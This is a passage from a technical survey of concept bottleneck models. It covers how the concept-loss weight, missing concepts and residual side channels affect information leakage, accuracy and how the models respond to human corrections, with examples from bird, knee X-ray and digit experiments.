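The knee X-ray experiments showed little trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy. The joint model did better on the task than the standard network, by several times the variation between random seeds. Its concept error was higher than the sequential model's, but only by about as much as its own results varied between seeds.

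There was some trade-off on the birds. The standard network predicted the species most accurately, followed by the joint model and then the sequential model. The two bottlenecks made almost the same number of concept mistakes, about 3.8 per photograph for the sequential model and 3.5 for the joint one.

Each joint result comes from a single value of λ, chosen for its task accuracy provided concept accuracy stayed high. What counts as "high" is a matter of judgement. The joint model also had one more setting to tune than the models it was compared with, which gives it a slight advantage.

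### What a larger λ guarantees

Part of the result of a sweep over λ is a matter of arithmetic. Write T for the task loss and K for the concept loss, both summed over the training set. Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂ and suppose that training finds the exact minimum for each. Neither solution can beat the other at the other's own weight, so

T₁ + λ₁K₁ ≤ T₂ + λ₁K₂ and T₂ + λ₂K₂ ≤ T₁ + λ₂K₁.

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(K₂ − K₁) ≤ 0. So K₂ ≤ K₁, and the first line then gives T₂ ≥ T₁. Raising λ therefore never increases the concept loss or decreases the task loss on the training data.

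Koh and colleagues' test results break this rule twice. On the X-rays, the standard network had the highest task error when it should have had the lowest. On the birds, the joint model had a lower concept error than the sequential model, which should have had the lowest. The inequality applies only to the training data and only when training reaches the minimum, so these reversals must come from testing on new images or from stopping short of the minimum. A trade-off curve drawn on test data therefore reflects both how far the two losses conflict and how much learning one helps the network generalise on the other.

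The second effect can be large. Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, using one kind of background for each species. All robins might appear against the sky, for example. They shuffled the pairing for the test images, so robins might now appear on grassy plains.

| Training | Species error, original photographs | Species error, shuffled backgrounds | Concept error, shuffled backgrounds |
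|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (λ = 0) | 17.5% | 62.7% | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential (λ → ∞) | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

On the shuffled photographs, the standard network goes from best to worst, and the joint model's lead over the other bottlenecks shrinks to less than the variation between seeds. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each concept, so "black wing" appears against many backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any of them. The protection is only partial, since the concept errors roughly doubled. They also built the dataset to be adversarial, and they don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. Still, anyone who chose λ from the original photographs alone would have picked a small value, when a larger one would have done better on the shuffled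 ones.

### When the weight is too small

Koh and colleagues also trained a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, a hundredth of the value they had selected. When they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its task error increased slightly, although the same change substantially reduced the task error of the other knee models.

This can happen because of how the two losses balance. With squared error, a concept score settles at a distance from its annotation equal to the task gradient divided by 2λ. If that gradient is 0.02, the distance is 0.01 standard deviations at λ = 1 and a full standard deviation at λ = 0.01. In practice the gradient would change too, but the distance would still grow as λ shrinks. The label predictor f then learns to use the shifted scores, so a correct value entered by a radiologist means something different in the code f has learned.

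The independent model, whose f was trained only on the true concepts, is at the opposite extreme and improved the most when all the predicted concepts were corrected. Koh and colleagues concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how much a model will improve when its concepts are corrected.

λ alone does not determine whether corrections work. On the bird dataset, they failed only in the joint model that passed on logits, and worked in the joint model with the same λ that passed on probabilities. A failed intervention is therefore not by itself a reason to raise λ, since changing what passes through the bottleneck may be easier.

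These bird results also rest on optimistic assumptions about the human expert. The simulated expert never misjudges a concept, and the experiment treats all birds of a species as having the same concept values.

### Leakage falls, then stops falling

Apart from interventions, Koh and colleagues evaluated the concepts only by concept error, which can be low even when a model leaks. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment but measured leakage, computing their two leakage scores for soft and logit bottlenecks trained over a range of λ.

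Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and logit models retained more of it than soft models. In this set-up, raising λ beyond roughly 10 could prevent a model from learning the task or make its leakage rise again.

The earlier two-bit example suggests why it levels off. Under a heavier weight, the encoder can move its scores from 0.9 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 0.999, which cuts the concept loss to about a tenth while the scores still encode the hidden bit.

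The same numbers may explain why logits are worse. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 0.09 in the first pair to 0.009 in the second, so a soft label predictor needs to be ten times steeper to tell them apart. The corresponding logits are 2.2 and 4.6 for the first pair, and 4.6 and 6.9 for the second. The gap between the logits barely changes (2.4 against 2.3), so a logit label predictor can keep using it with almost the same weights.

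Some leakage would probably remain even with an infinite weight on the concept loss, since the knee encoders that Margeloiu and colleagues trained on concept labels alone still leaked a little. An encoder gives an intermediate score when its prediction of a bone spur is uncertain, and the cause of that uncertainty may be related to the severity of the disease.

The problems at weights above 10 are harder to explain. Leakage can rise without violating the inequality for T and K, because leakage is not a term in the loss. The failure to learn the task looks like an optimisation problem. When the concept loss makes up nearly all of the total loss, a learning rate or stopping rule that suits the total may leave f only partly trained. This explanation is a guess, and the figure of 10 applies only to their set-up.

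### Where the leakage goes in concept embedding models

In concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision moves leakage from the probabilities supervised by the concept labels to the vectors that f takes as input.

In the two-bit example, the encoder can again leak the hidden bit. Suppose the network gives the annotated bit a probability of exactly 1 whenever it is present, so that the concept loss is as low as it can be. One coordinate of v⁺, the vector for "present", can still be +1 if the hidden bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the label predictor can use that coordinate to get every label right. This leak adds nothing to the concept loss, whereas in a soft bottleneck it added at least a small amount, so no weight on the concept loss can discourage it.

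A sweep that measures only the probabilities would therefore be misleading. As the weight rises, the probabilities look cleaner and task accuracy hardly drops, because the information f needs has moved somewhere the sweep does not measure. The 2025 preprint said that these models leak substantially "regardless of the hyperparameter choice". The abstract of the journal version by Parisini and colleagues omits that phrase and presents the models as a case study.

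This counts against the claim Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made when they introduced the architecture in 2022, that it goes beyond the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Part of the disagreement arises because their alignment score does not penalise a vector for containing more information than the label. The models escape the trade-off when measured by that score. If the extra information is penalised, the trade-off returns, and increasing the concept weight does not remove it.

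Espinosa Zarlenga has since responded to the general charge. He does not deny that the vectors leak, but argues that the leaked information remains after a correction and that training with random corrections (RandInt) teaches f to respond to them. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, embedding models trained without RandInt were indeed among the leaky models that corrections did not help.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that leaked information about the task can be useful if it is well controlled and the concepts are incomplete, but that leaked information about other concepts is always undesirable. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence works well for task information. It is weaker for information about other concepts, because someone who corrects the crown colour may leave a copy of the old value in the vector for "black wing". Good average accuracy after corrections suggests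 that f mostly ignores such copies, but it doesn't show that they are absent.

### Paying for leakage directly

An alternative to raising λ is to add a term that charges for leakage itself. Take Makonnen and colleagues' measure, I(Y; Ĉ | C), and suppose for the moment that one could compute it exactly. The loss becomes

task loss + λ · concept loss + γ · I(Y; Ĉ | C).

The task loss of a leaky bottleneck is at least H(Y | C) − I(Y; Ĉ | C), so leakage can reduce the task loss by at most the amount of leakage. If γ is 1 or more, the penalty offsets the whole reduction. In the two-bit example, the leak reduces the task loss by up to 0.347 nats but now adds 0.347 nats of penalty and a little concept loss. It therefore no longer lowers the total loss, whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.99 or 0.99 and 0.999.

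When the concept set is incomplete, a leakage penalty lowers accuracy to the most the concepts alone allow, which is 75% in the two-bit example.

The penalty also has two practical difficulties. This quantity is always zero when the concept set is complete, so the penalty would have to use surplus information for each concept separately. The estimate also has to keep up with the encoder as it changes during training, and the encoder might learn to keep the information in a form that a weak estimator can't detect instead of removing it. f-CBM, a 2026 bottleneck model for multimodal data, trains with a penalty on leakage.

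Espinosa Zarlenga takes the other route and makes leakage compatible with corrections. He adds a second task loss, computed after setting every concept to its true value:

task loss + λ · concept loss + λ_int · task loss with true concepts.

As λ_int grows, this scheme approaches independent training, in which f learns only from corrected bottlenecks. The extra term requires one more pass through the label predictor and added about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

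On the two-bit example, it discourages the most damaging leak. The earlier steep label predictor treats a score of 1 as near-certain evidence for y = 1, so when the true concept is inserted, it is confidently wrong whenever the hidden bit is 0. Its loss on corrected inputs is about 1.40 nats, against 0.347 for a predictor whose output reflects the uncertainty about the hidden bit. At λ_int = 1, this extra loss is larger than the reduction in loss from the leak. Milder leaks can survive, as long as f gives a sensible prediction at exactly 1.

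In the 22-concept bird experiments, three designs began responding to corrections when the concept loss was weighted strongly: the joint logit bottleneck, the embedding model without RandInt, and a bottleneck with 500 unlabelled units beside the concepts. The bottleneck with unlabelled units lost neither task accuracy nor concept accuracy. Koh and colleagues' X-ray control failed in a similar way, so a strong weight might have helped there too, but nobody seems to have tried it on the knee X-rays.

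Removing the leakage limits accuracy, but it is necessary if people will read the concept scores as a full account of the model's answer. People who mainly want to correct the model can keep the accuracy and train the model to respond well to corrections.

### Choosing λ

No single number from these experiments carries over to a new dataset, but together they suggest a way of finding one.

1. Convert λ to a weight on the average concept loss, and try values spaced by factors of about three, with several random seeds for each. Include the standard network and a sequential model as the two ends.
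2. For every model, record task error, concept error, and task error after correcting all the concepts. Measure leakage on whatever f actually receives. In an embedding model that means the vectors.
3. Throw out any value at which correct concepts make the answers worse, as they did at λ = 0.01 on the X-rays. If this happens throughout the range, try passing on probabilities instead of logits, or train with corrected concepts, before raising λ further.
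4. Among the values that remain, find where leakage stops falling, and take the smallest λ on that plateau. Going higher buys nothing and risks the failures that Parisini and colleagues saw.
5. If task accuracy at that point is too low, suspect the concept set or the form of f. A smaller λ would raise accuracy by letting the missing information leak in, which is a decision to make openly.
6. Check the chosen model on images that played no part in the choice, including some from a different source.

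The fourth step assumes that the goal is low leakage. A designer who accepts leakage that remains after corrections would instead choose λ by concept error and judge the rest by the error after corrections.

Even a careful sweep of λ, the weight on the concept loss, leaves the concept labels unchanged. When every bird of a class gets the same labels, a larger λ only trains the encoder harder to reproduce them, including the ones that are wrong for the bird in the picture.

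## Experiments that remove concepts from the annotation set

Researchers can also keep λ fixed and change which concepts have labels. They take a dataset whose concepts determine the answer, withhold the labels for some concepts, train a bottleneck on the rest, and compare it with one trained on the full set. Because they still have the withheld labels, they know what the bottleneck is missing and can calculate the best accuracy possible from the true values of the remaining concepts. If the labels are correct, a model can exceed that accuracy only by using information that the remaining concepts do not carry.

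### Concepts that are useless for the task

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concepts were false for all the remaining images, half of which showed odd digits, so a label predictor that received the true concept values could only guess. They trained the encoder on the concept labels and froze it, then trained a label predictor on the concept probabilities it predicted, which was right 69% of the time.

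Joint training can't be the cause, because the encoder was trained without the odd-or-even labels. Its probabilities still varied from image to image in a way that followed the general layout of the data. The scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. A classifier that received only this component classified images as odd or even with 86% accuracy.

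Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reran the test with 3 and 4 as the two digits. Accuracy was 67.3% with probabilities and 50.5% with binary values. When they put the 3s and 4s back, accuracy was 64.2% with probabilities and 59.6% with binary values. The binary result is close to the 60% expected from a model that recognises a fifth of the images and guesses on the rest.

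Rounding removes this leak, but it also discards the encoder's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues therefore ran the encoder many times with random units switched off, rounded each result, and averaged the rounded values. On the digits, accuracy stayed at chance (50.2%). On an artificial dataset in which uncertainty about the concept helps predict the answer, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 95.2%. Lockhart and colleagues consider this gain legitimate, but under Makonnen and colleagues' definition it is also leakage, because the true concept value barely helps predict the answer in that dataset.

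Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that binary values solve the problem. They replaced the named concepts with random ones, each defined by a random plane through the space of pixel values. A concept was true for images on one side of its plane and false for images on the other. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from binary values | Accuracy from soft scores |
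|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

They take the binary column as a sign that hard concepts can also encode more than intended. But the side of a plane an image falls on may itself be informative about the digit, in which case it isn't leakage in the sense used here. The gap between the columns, which grows from 3 points to 14 as concepts are added, is better evidence of leakage. Leakage complicates experiments that remove concepts, because removing a concept takes away both information about the task and a score that could have leaked extra information.

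### Withholding one concept of three

Mahinpei and colleagues also built a dataset from three independent random numbers, x, y and z. The concepts are whether each number is positive, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. The network receives seven features computed from the numbers, and its two parts train jointly.

With labels for x and y only, the ceiling on accuracy is 75%. Half of the time x and y agree and determine the answer. Otherwise it depends on z, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The paper's appendix gives a ceiling of about 83%, but counting the eight combinations gives 75%, which a classifier trained on the true values also reached. The corresponding AUC ceiling is 0.875. With the same two concepts, the jointly trained bottleneck reached an AUC of 0.999, and its accuracy was above 90% for every λ up to 0.1 but dropped considerably at large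 values of λ.

The test for the missing information was to predict z from each concept score alone. Because the three concepts are independent, a score that encodes only x or only y should give an AUC of 0.5. In the model with all three labels, the AUCs were already 0.64 and 0.66. Without the label for z, they rose to 0.75 and 0.74. The scores also became slightly worse at predicting their own concepts, with AUCs falling from more than 0.999 to 0.97 and 0.98. These are still high, so someone who checked only the concept predictions could easily miss the leak.

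Mahinpei and colleagues also found that the leak distorted the explanation. In the learned label predictor, x appeared more important than it should, even though all three concepts count equally in the rule that generated the answers.

How much information beyond the concepts passes through the bottleneck depends on the network's design as well as on the concepts. In another of their artificial datasets, the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy, but a sequential bottleneck reached 95.9%. Adding a sigmoid to the concept scores lowered this to 89.5% with the same data and labels. High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the chosen concepts are the right ones.

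### Missing concepts or a label predictor that is too simple

Parisini and colleagues removed roughly a third of the concepts from three datasets. The accuracy attainable from the true concepts fell from 1.000 to 0.786, 0.749 and 0.655. Leakage rose in eight of the nine model classes they tested.

A companion test kept the concepts but used a label predictor f that was too simple for the task. Leakage rose in seven of nine classes. The encoder can distort its scores until a simple f can use them, as in the earlier example with two annotated bits.

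The researchers know which cause they introduced in these experiments, but the two are hard to tell apart in a finished model. With either one, the model is more accurate using its own scores than f could be using true concept values, and correcting the concepts helps less than it should or does harm.

Training a more flexible predictor on the true concepts can help distinguish an f that is too simple from an incomplete concept set. If the new predictor does much better than f, f is too simple. If it does no better, the concept set may be incomplete, but the labels may also be noisy, or the predictor may not have enough data. Twenty yes-or-no concepts, for example, have over a million combinations, most of which will never occur in a training set. The leakage measure of Makonnen and colleagues can in principle separate the two causes, because it is zero whenever the concepts determine the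 answer. But estimating it also requires a good classifier trained on the true concepts, so it is limited by the same shortage of data.

The two problems have different remedies. Replacing a too-simple f with a more flexible one requires no new labels, although people will find it harder to read than a list of weights. Completing the concept set requires someone to think of the missing concepts and annotate them. A too-simple f may also explain why corrections to Koh and colleagues' knee model helped less when the label predictor was linear.

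### Fewer concepts for the birds

Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of concepts used to train soft bottlenecks on CUB. The class-level labels for all 112 concepts together determine the species, so any missing information about the species results from removing concepts. Models that limit leakage lost the most accuracy as the set shrank, and his main example is independently trained bottlenecks.

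An independently trained f isn't trained on the encoder's scores, so it can't learn to use extra information in them, whereas joint training rewards the encoder for adding the missing information. Sequential training should fall in between, since f can learn to use whatever the scores happen to contain, but the encoder isn't rewarded for adding more.

For most of his other experiments, he kept 7 of the 28 concept groups, chosen at random, which left 22 concepts. With this smaller set, several leaky designs no longer improved when he supplied correct concept values. As a control, he trained the same designs on all 112 concepts, and every design improved with corrections. Some improved much less than the independent bottleneck, and concept embedding models trained without random corrections hardly improved.

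So leakage made corrections fail only in combination with missing concepts, probably for two reasons. In a plain bottleneck, a correction overwrites the leaked information along with the score. With a complete set of concepts, the other corrections make up for this loss, but with only 22 concepts they cannot. In a model with many unlabelled units, the correction erases nothing, but f may have learned to rely on those units and give the concepts little weight.

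### The case against using an incomplete set

One response to these results is to avoid concept-based models when the concept set can't be completed. A bottleneck is meant to let people read the model's reasons, but if leakage makes up for missing concepts, the displayed concepts misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

Mahinpei and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. If soft scores predict the answer much better than binary values do, they take this as a sign that the concepts need revising. They suggest that experts replace the concepts or divide them into more useful ones, which works only if an expert can identify what is missing.

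Some tasks make a complete concept set impossible. In *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024) predict how long an aircraft engine will keep working. Their concepts record which components, such as the fan or a turbine, are degrading. Four yes-or-no concepts have 16 combinations, so a model that used only their true values could give at most 16 different predictions. A worn turbine and a badly worn one would get the same prediction. The researchers report that concept-based models can match or exceed ordinary networks on this task, and they credit rich concept representations. Those representations presumably carry information about how severe the wear is, which is leakage even though a maintenance engineer would want the model to use it.

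### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Using concepts proposed by other models does not solve the problem, since the resulting bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He also cites user studies to argue that people dislike giving up accuracy, even for a more interpretable model. A useful model therefore needs some leakage, which researchers should control instead of trying to eliminate.

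He was also lead author on the 2022 paper that introduced concept embedding models, one of the leaky designs he defends. This does not count against the argument, but it is a reason for other groups to repeat the experiments, which largely reuse code and settings from his earlier work.

He uses "benign leakage" to mean leakage that supplies information the concepts lack without interfering with corrections. To encourage it, he adds the second task loss described earlier, which has weight λ_int and uses the true value of every concept. This loss penalises a model for ignoring the concepts, because f could have used their true values to predict better, and for storing extra information where a correction will destroy it.

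He tried weights of 0, 1, 5 and 10 for λ_int and chose the one with the largest area under the intervention curve on validation data, which was 5 or 10 for the bird models. He did not change the weight on the concept loss. All six designs he trained with the added term on 22 concepts, including post-hoc bottlenecks with and without a path around the concepts, responded better to corrections.

The experiments on other data used incomplete or noisy concept sets: all 312 bird attributes, 143 machine-generated concepts for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 9 of the 85 attributes in a newer version of the animal dataset. The last dataset was a collection of scenes with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. Models that keep their extra information after a correction again responded well. For the scenes, 75% of the unlabelled units were also switched off at random during training,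 to stop the model from memorising images and push it to use the concepts.

On the animal data with only nine concepts, even joint soft bottlenecks became more accurate than independent ones before any corrections, but correcting the first concepts lowered their accuracy. The method's added term does not stop corrections from erasing what these models store in their concept scores, so a user who corrects one or two concepts may get a worse answer than one who corrects none.

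The training loss may be another reason for the drop. It trains f on bottlenecks with either no concepts or every concept corrected, but a real user will usually correct only some of them. Concept embedding models are trained with random corrections that include these partial cases, which may be why they work well with partial corrections.

### How far the argument goes

Some leakage is necessary if the model has to predict as well as an unrestricted network, but this does not establish that a leaky model should count as a concept bottleneck. An ordinary network could also be trained to predict concepts as a side output. The leaky bottleneck's advantage over such a network is that people can correct it, and Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments support that advantage well.

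These experiments support his claims about interpretability less well. He replies that leak-free models with missing concepts can't fully explain the right answer either, but he overlooks the difference between explaining the right answer and explaining the model's answer. When an independent bottleneck with binary concept values misidentifies a bird, its 22 values and their weights fully explain the mistake. A person can see that the concepts were too few to separate two species. In the model with 500 unlabelled units, the same 22 concepts explain only part of any answer, right or wrong, and a person can't tell how large a part without examining the other units.

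Leakage that meets the definition of "benign" can also cause errors on new data. The definition requires the extra information to cover everything in the input that helps predict the answer, including accidental patterns. Suppose one clinic treats the most severe cases of osteoarthritis and puts a small marker on its X-rays. The marker helps predict the grade even when all the annotated concepts are known. A model that stored it in a separate unit could meet both conditions for benign leakage. Corrections would work well on test images from the same clinics, but the grades could be badly wrong at a new clinic.

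Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can carry such shortcuts, but sets the concern aside because any neural network can learn one. That is true, but protection from shortcuts is one reason to force a network to use named concepts. In Koh and colleagues' experiment with shuffled backgrounds, the bottleneck models made fewer mistakes than the standard network. A channel for unnamed information could remove some of that protection.

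There is also no established way to check whether a particular model's leakage is benign. Espinosa Zarlenga judges this mainly from intervention curves and calls for better measures. Experiments that remove concepts offer a more direct check, because the researcher still has the withheld labels. A probe could test whether the unlabelled units contain the withheld concepts. If they do, the extra accuracy would come at least partly from properties people can name. The class-level bird labels suit this test poorly, because a probe could recover every withheld concept from a unit that encoded only the species. The knee X-rays would suit it better, because two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

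## Adding an unsupervised path beside the concepts

When the annotations omit something the task needs, designers often add a second path from the input to the answer. The label predictor f then receives the concept scores ĉ together with extra values z that have no labels:

ŷ = f(ĉ, z).

Papers call z a residual or a side channel. The task loss trains z to carry whatever information lowers the error, so a model with a large enough z can match the accuracy of an ordinary network. The concept loss applies only to ĉ and does not constrain what z contains.

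The residual z can therefore duplicate the annotated concepts. Suppose a linear f should raise the knee grade by 2 when a bone spur is present, and one residual unit has become an exact copy of the spur score. A weight of 2 on the concept and 0 on the copy fits the training data as well as 1 on each, but a penalty on squared weights is smaller for the even split (1² + 1² = 2, against 2² = 4). If the encoder misses a spur, both units are 0. A radiologist who corrects the concept changes only one of them, so with the even split the grade rises by 1 instead of 2, or by only 0.2 if there are nine copies.

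### Hybrid bottlenecks

The simplest version appends m unlabelled units to the k concept scores. Later papers credit this hybrid bottleneck to Mahinpei and colleagues. The model is trained with the usual joint loss, but the concept term covers only the k labelled units. Sawada and Nakamura's model, which has 144 unsupervised concepts, belongs to the same family.

Forest and colleagues put 60 unlabelled units beside the four concepts in their aircraft engine model. The typical error was 12.50 flights for a bottleneck that passed on binary concepts, 8.08 for one that passed on probabilities, 6.65 for the hybrid, and 6.79 for an ordinary network. The extra units did not make the concept predictions worse, since the hybrid's concept accuracy was 92.9%, against 92.8% for the bottleneck with probabilities. These figures don't measure how much of the hybrid's answer came from the concepts.

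### Hard concepts with a side channel

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) wanted to give the missing information a separate channel so that it wouldn't leak through the concept scores. They passed only binary concepts to f, which lowers accuracy because the concept set may be incomplete and because an encoder that predicts each concept separately can't represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other.

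To fix the second problem, they made the encoder autoregressive, so it predicts the concepts in order, each from the input and those already predicted. The model draws 200 lists of concepts for each input and averages the resulting predictions. On the birds, with all 112 concepts, this encoder got every concept right for 81.4% of photographs, compared with 68.0% for an ordinary hard bottleneck and at most about 48% for soft ones. Its species accuracy was 81.7%, within one percentage point of the best soft model's.

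To account for missing concepts, they added binary side-channel units z, 100 for the bird task and 20 for a hospital task whose concepts describe abnormal vital signs. During training, the label predictor f receives the true concepts and sampled values of z. A small extra network learns to predict z from the concepts alone, so the model can predict labels without using the side channel.

Havasi and colleagues then withheld some concepts. The model with the side channel was about as accurate as a joint soft bottleneck trained on the same concepts. When they instead inferred z from the concepts, its accuracy fell to that of a hard bottleneck without a side channel. They concluded that the side channel carries the information that soft models leak.

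The same comparison gives a completeness score, I(Y; C)/I(Y; C, X), which is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. For example, if the answer has an entropy of 2 nats, and the model's log loss is 0.8 when it predicts z from the concepts and 0.5 when it computes z from the image, the score is (2 − 0.8)/(2 − 0.5) = 0.8.

Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might encode the answer and make corrections useless. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections worked as well as in a model trained on the complete set of concepts, except in bird models trained on only one or two concept groups. But they tested only correct concept values, and later experiments showed that a model can pass this test while relying heavily on a side channel.

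### Fitting the residual afterwards

Another way to protect the concepts is to train the concept-based part first. The hybrid post-hoc bottleneck freezes it, then trains a second predictor r on the original network's representation h and adds the two outputs:

ŷ = f(ĉ) + r(h).

f is trained before r is added, so r can't reduce the weight f gives the concepts. Correcting a concept changes the answer by exactly f(c) − f(ĉ), however large r is.

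But r learns to make up for the mistakes of f(ĉ), including those caused by wrong concept predictions. Suppose the encoder misses a bone spur in a grade 2 knee. The concept part gives a grade of 1, and r has learned to add 1 for images like this, so the total is correctly 2. When the radiologist corrects the spur concept, the concept part rises to 2, but r still adds 1, so the grade becomes 3.

A related design, the incremental residual bottleneck, is meant to turn the residual into named concepts. As Marcou and colleagues describe it, the method adds residual directions for information missing from the existing concepts, then tries to match those directions with further concepts that people can name.

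### Separating the residual from the concepts

One way to keep z from duplicating the concepts is to train it to share no information with them. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods for doing this. The first penalises the covariance between the concept units and z. The second, iterative normalisation, rescales and rotates all the units in each batch so that they become uncorrelated. These two remove only linear relationships. The third also targets nonlinear ones by penalising an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between the concepts and z.

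In all these models f received the true concepts during training. The researchers then tested each model with its own predicted concepts, with the true ones, with concepts taken from another random image, and with a random residual. The accuracies on birds with class-level labels were:

| Model | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, no residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
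| Residual, no separation | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Iterative normalisation | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The model without any separation gains 14 points when given the true concepts, but it is still right 75% of the time when given the concepts of a different bird, so the gain alone does not show that it relies heavily on its concepts. The label predictor for birds is a single linear layer, which suggests an explanation. True concepts slightly raise the score of the right species, which is enough to correct the prediction when another species scores about the same, while a random bird's concepts slightly raise the score of a species that was rarely close to the top.

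Iterative normalisation and the mutual information penalty both score 96% with true concepts, but with random concepts one scores 60% and the other 19%. Zabounidis and colleagues concluded that gains from correct interventions do not show that a model has little leakage between its concepts and its residual.

The effect of separation on accuracy varied by dataset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the concepts were 20 broader categories of five classes each, so true concepts alone allow 20% accuracy. Every model with a residual reached 60%, so separation did not lower accuracy there. Supplying the true category raised accuracy to 72% without separation and to 83% with the mutual information penalty. On the knee X-rays, the penalty lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%, slightly below the plain bottleneck's 69%. With the noisy per-image bird labels, it lowered accuracy from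 76% to 73% because it made the model rely more on concepts that predicted the species poorly.

Independence is also a questionable goal. Joint space narrowing and bone spurs often occur together, so if only spurs have labels, a residual that is independent of them can't fully represent narrowing.

### Measuring and limiting reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that the amount of information the residual shares with the concepts is the wrong thing to control. A residual can determine most answers even when it is fully separated from the concepts, and a residual full of copied concepts does no harm if f does not use it.

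They raise a similar objection to the completeness score. Suppose the concepts determine the answer, z is a copy of the answer, and a linear f puts all its weight on z. Someone who knows the concepts can work out z, so the completeness score is a perfect 1, even though the concepts play no part in the model's answer.

Their alternative measures use. Each model can run in a default mode, where z comes from the image, and in a bottleneck mode, where the program replaces z with something that does not depend on the image. For a residual made of continuous numbers, that can be its average over the training set or a fixed vector learned for the purpose. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer. If switching off the side channel changes the answer for 300 of 1,000 faces, the score is 70%. (On a test set of that size, the bound they use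 gives a 95% interval of about 4.3 points either way. The paper's own example says 2, which is too narrow.)

The score counts only changed answers, so it misses changes in confidence. If one class is very common, both modes will usually predict it, and the score can be high for that reason alone.

To control reliance during training, Debot and Marra add a penalty to the loss:

task loss + α · concept loss + β · D(default prediction, bottleneck prediction),

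where D measures how far apart the two predicted distributions are. A larger β makes the side channel matter less. They used binary concepts and kept the task gradient out of the concept encoder, to stop information from leaking through the concept scores instead.

The experiments compared five designs on two datasets. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task was to predict attributes such as "young" from others such as "gray hair", which are not sufficient to determine the answer. The other task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts, which are sufficient. Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores, even on digit sums with a flexible f, where no side channel was needed. With the penalty, the flexible models reached high accuracy on the sums without relying on the side channel.

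When f was linear in the concepts, models trained with the penalty were either accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate, because a weighted sum of yes-or-no digit concepts can't pick out each possible total. A model that applies logical rules to the concepts had the same trouble at first, because its side channel was making up for poor rules rather than missing concepts. Once the researchers supplied rules from a decision tree, the model reached near-perfect accuracy and independence from the side channel.

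On CelebA, the loss of accuracy from the penalty could be small. The most accurate linear model reached 84.94% without the penalty, and the most accurate penalised model reached 84.75%. The penalty also moved many of the largest weights for "young" from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair". Requiring near-complete independence would probably reduce accuracy by more than 0.19 points, since that figure comes from choosing the penalised model with the highest accuracy.

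The penalty also made models respond more to corrections. It increased independence more than a method from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* that needs less compute, which randomly switches off the whole side channel during training. That method trains f to work without z but doesn't penalize using z when it is available.

### Corrections that leave the residual unchanged

In most of these designs, a correction changes ĉ but not z, which caused the double counting in the knee example. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the same problem can occur even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage. They constructed a case in which replacing a concept with its true value can increase the error by any amount. Espinosa Zarlenga, who proposed the conditions,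 is a co-author.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers trained hybrid bottlenecks on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They called a step harmful if the average task loss was higher than before any correction. After training with the extra task loss on fully corrected concepts, correcting every concept no longer left the loss above its starting value, but 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful step. Concept sets that left more of the task unexplained did worse.

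Their remedy penalises f and z whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were already small on average without the remedy, and an order counts as harmful however slight the increase. Still, a radiologist usually corrects one or two findings and stops, so the loss after those corrections matters more to her than the loss after every concept is corrected.

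### Letting a correction reach the residual

Marcou and colleagues change the residual along with the concept. They add residual logits to the stochastic bottleneck's normal distribution, so its covariance matrix also includes a block Σ_rc for the covariance between residuals (r) and concepts (c). A linear function f takes both the sampled concepts and the sampled residual units as input.

When a person corrects all the concepts, giving logits η′_c, the residual means shift by the rule that the stochastic bottleneck uses for related concepts:

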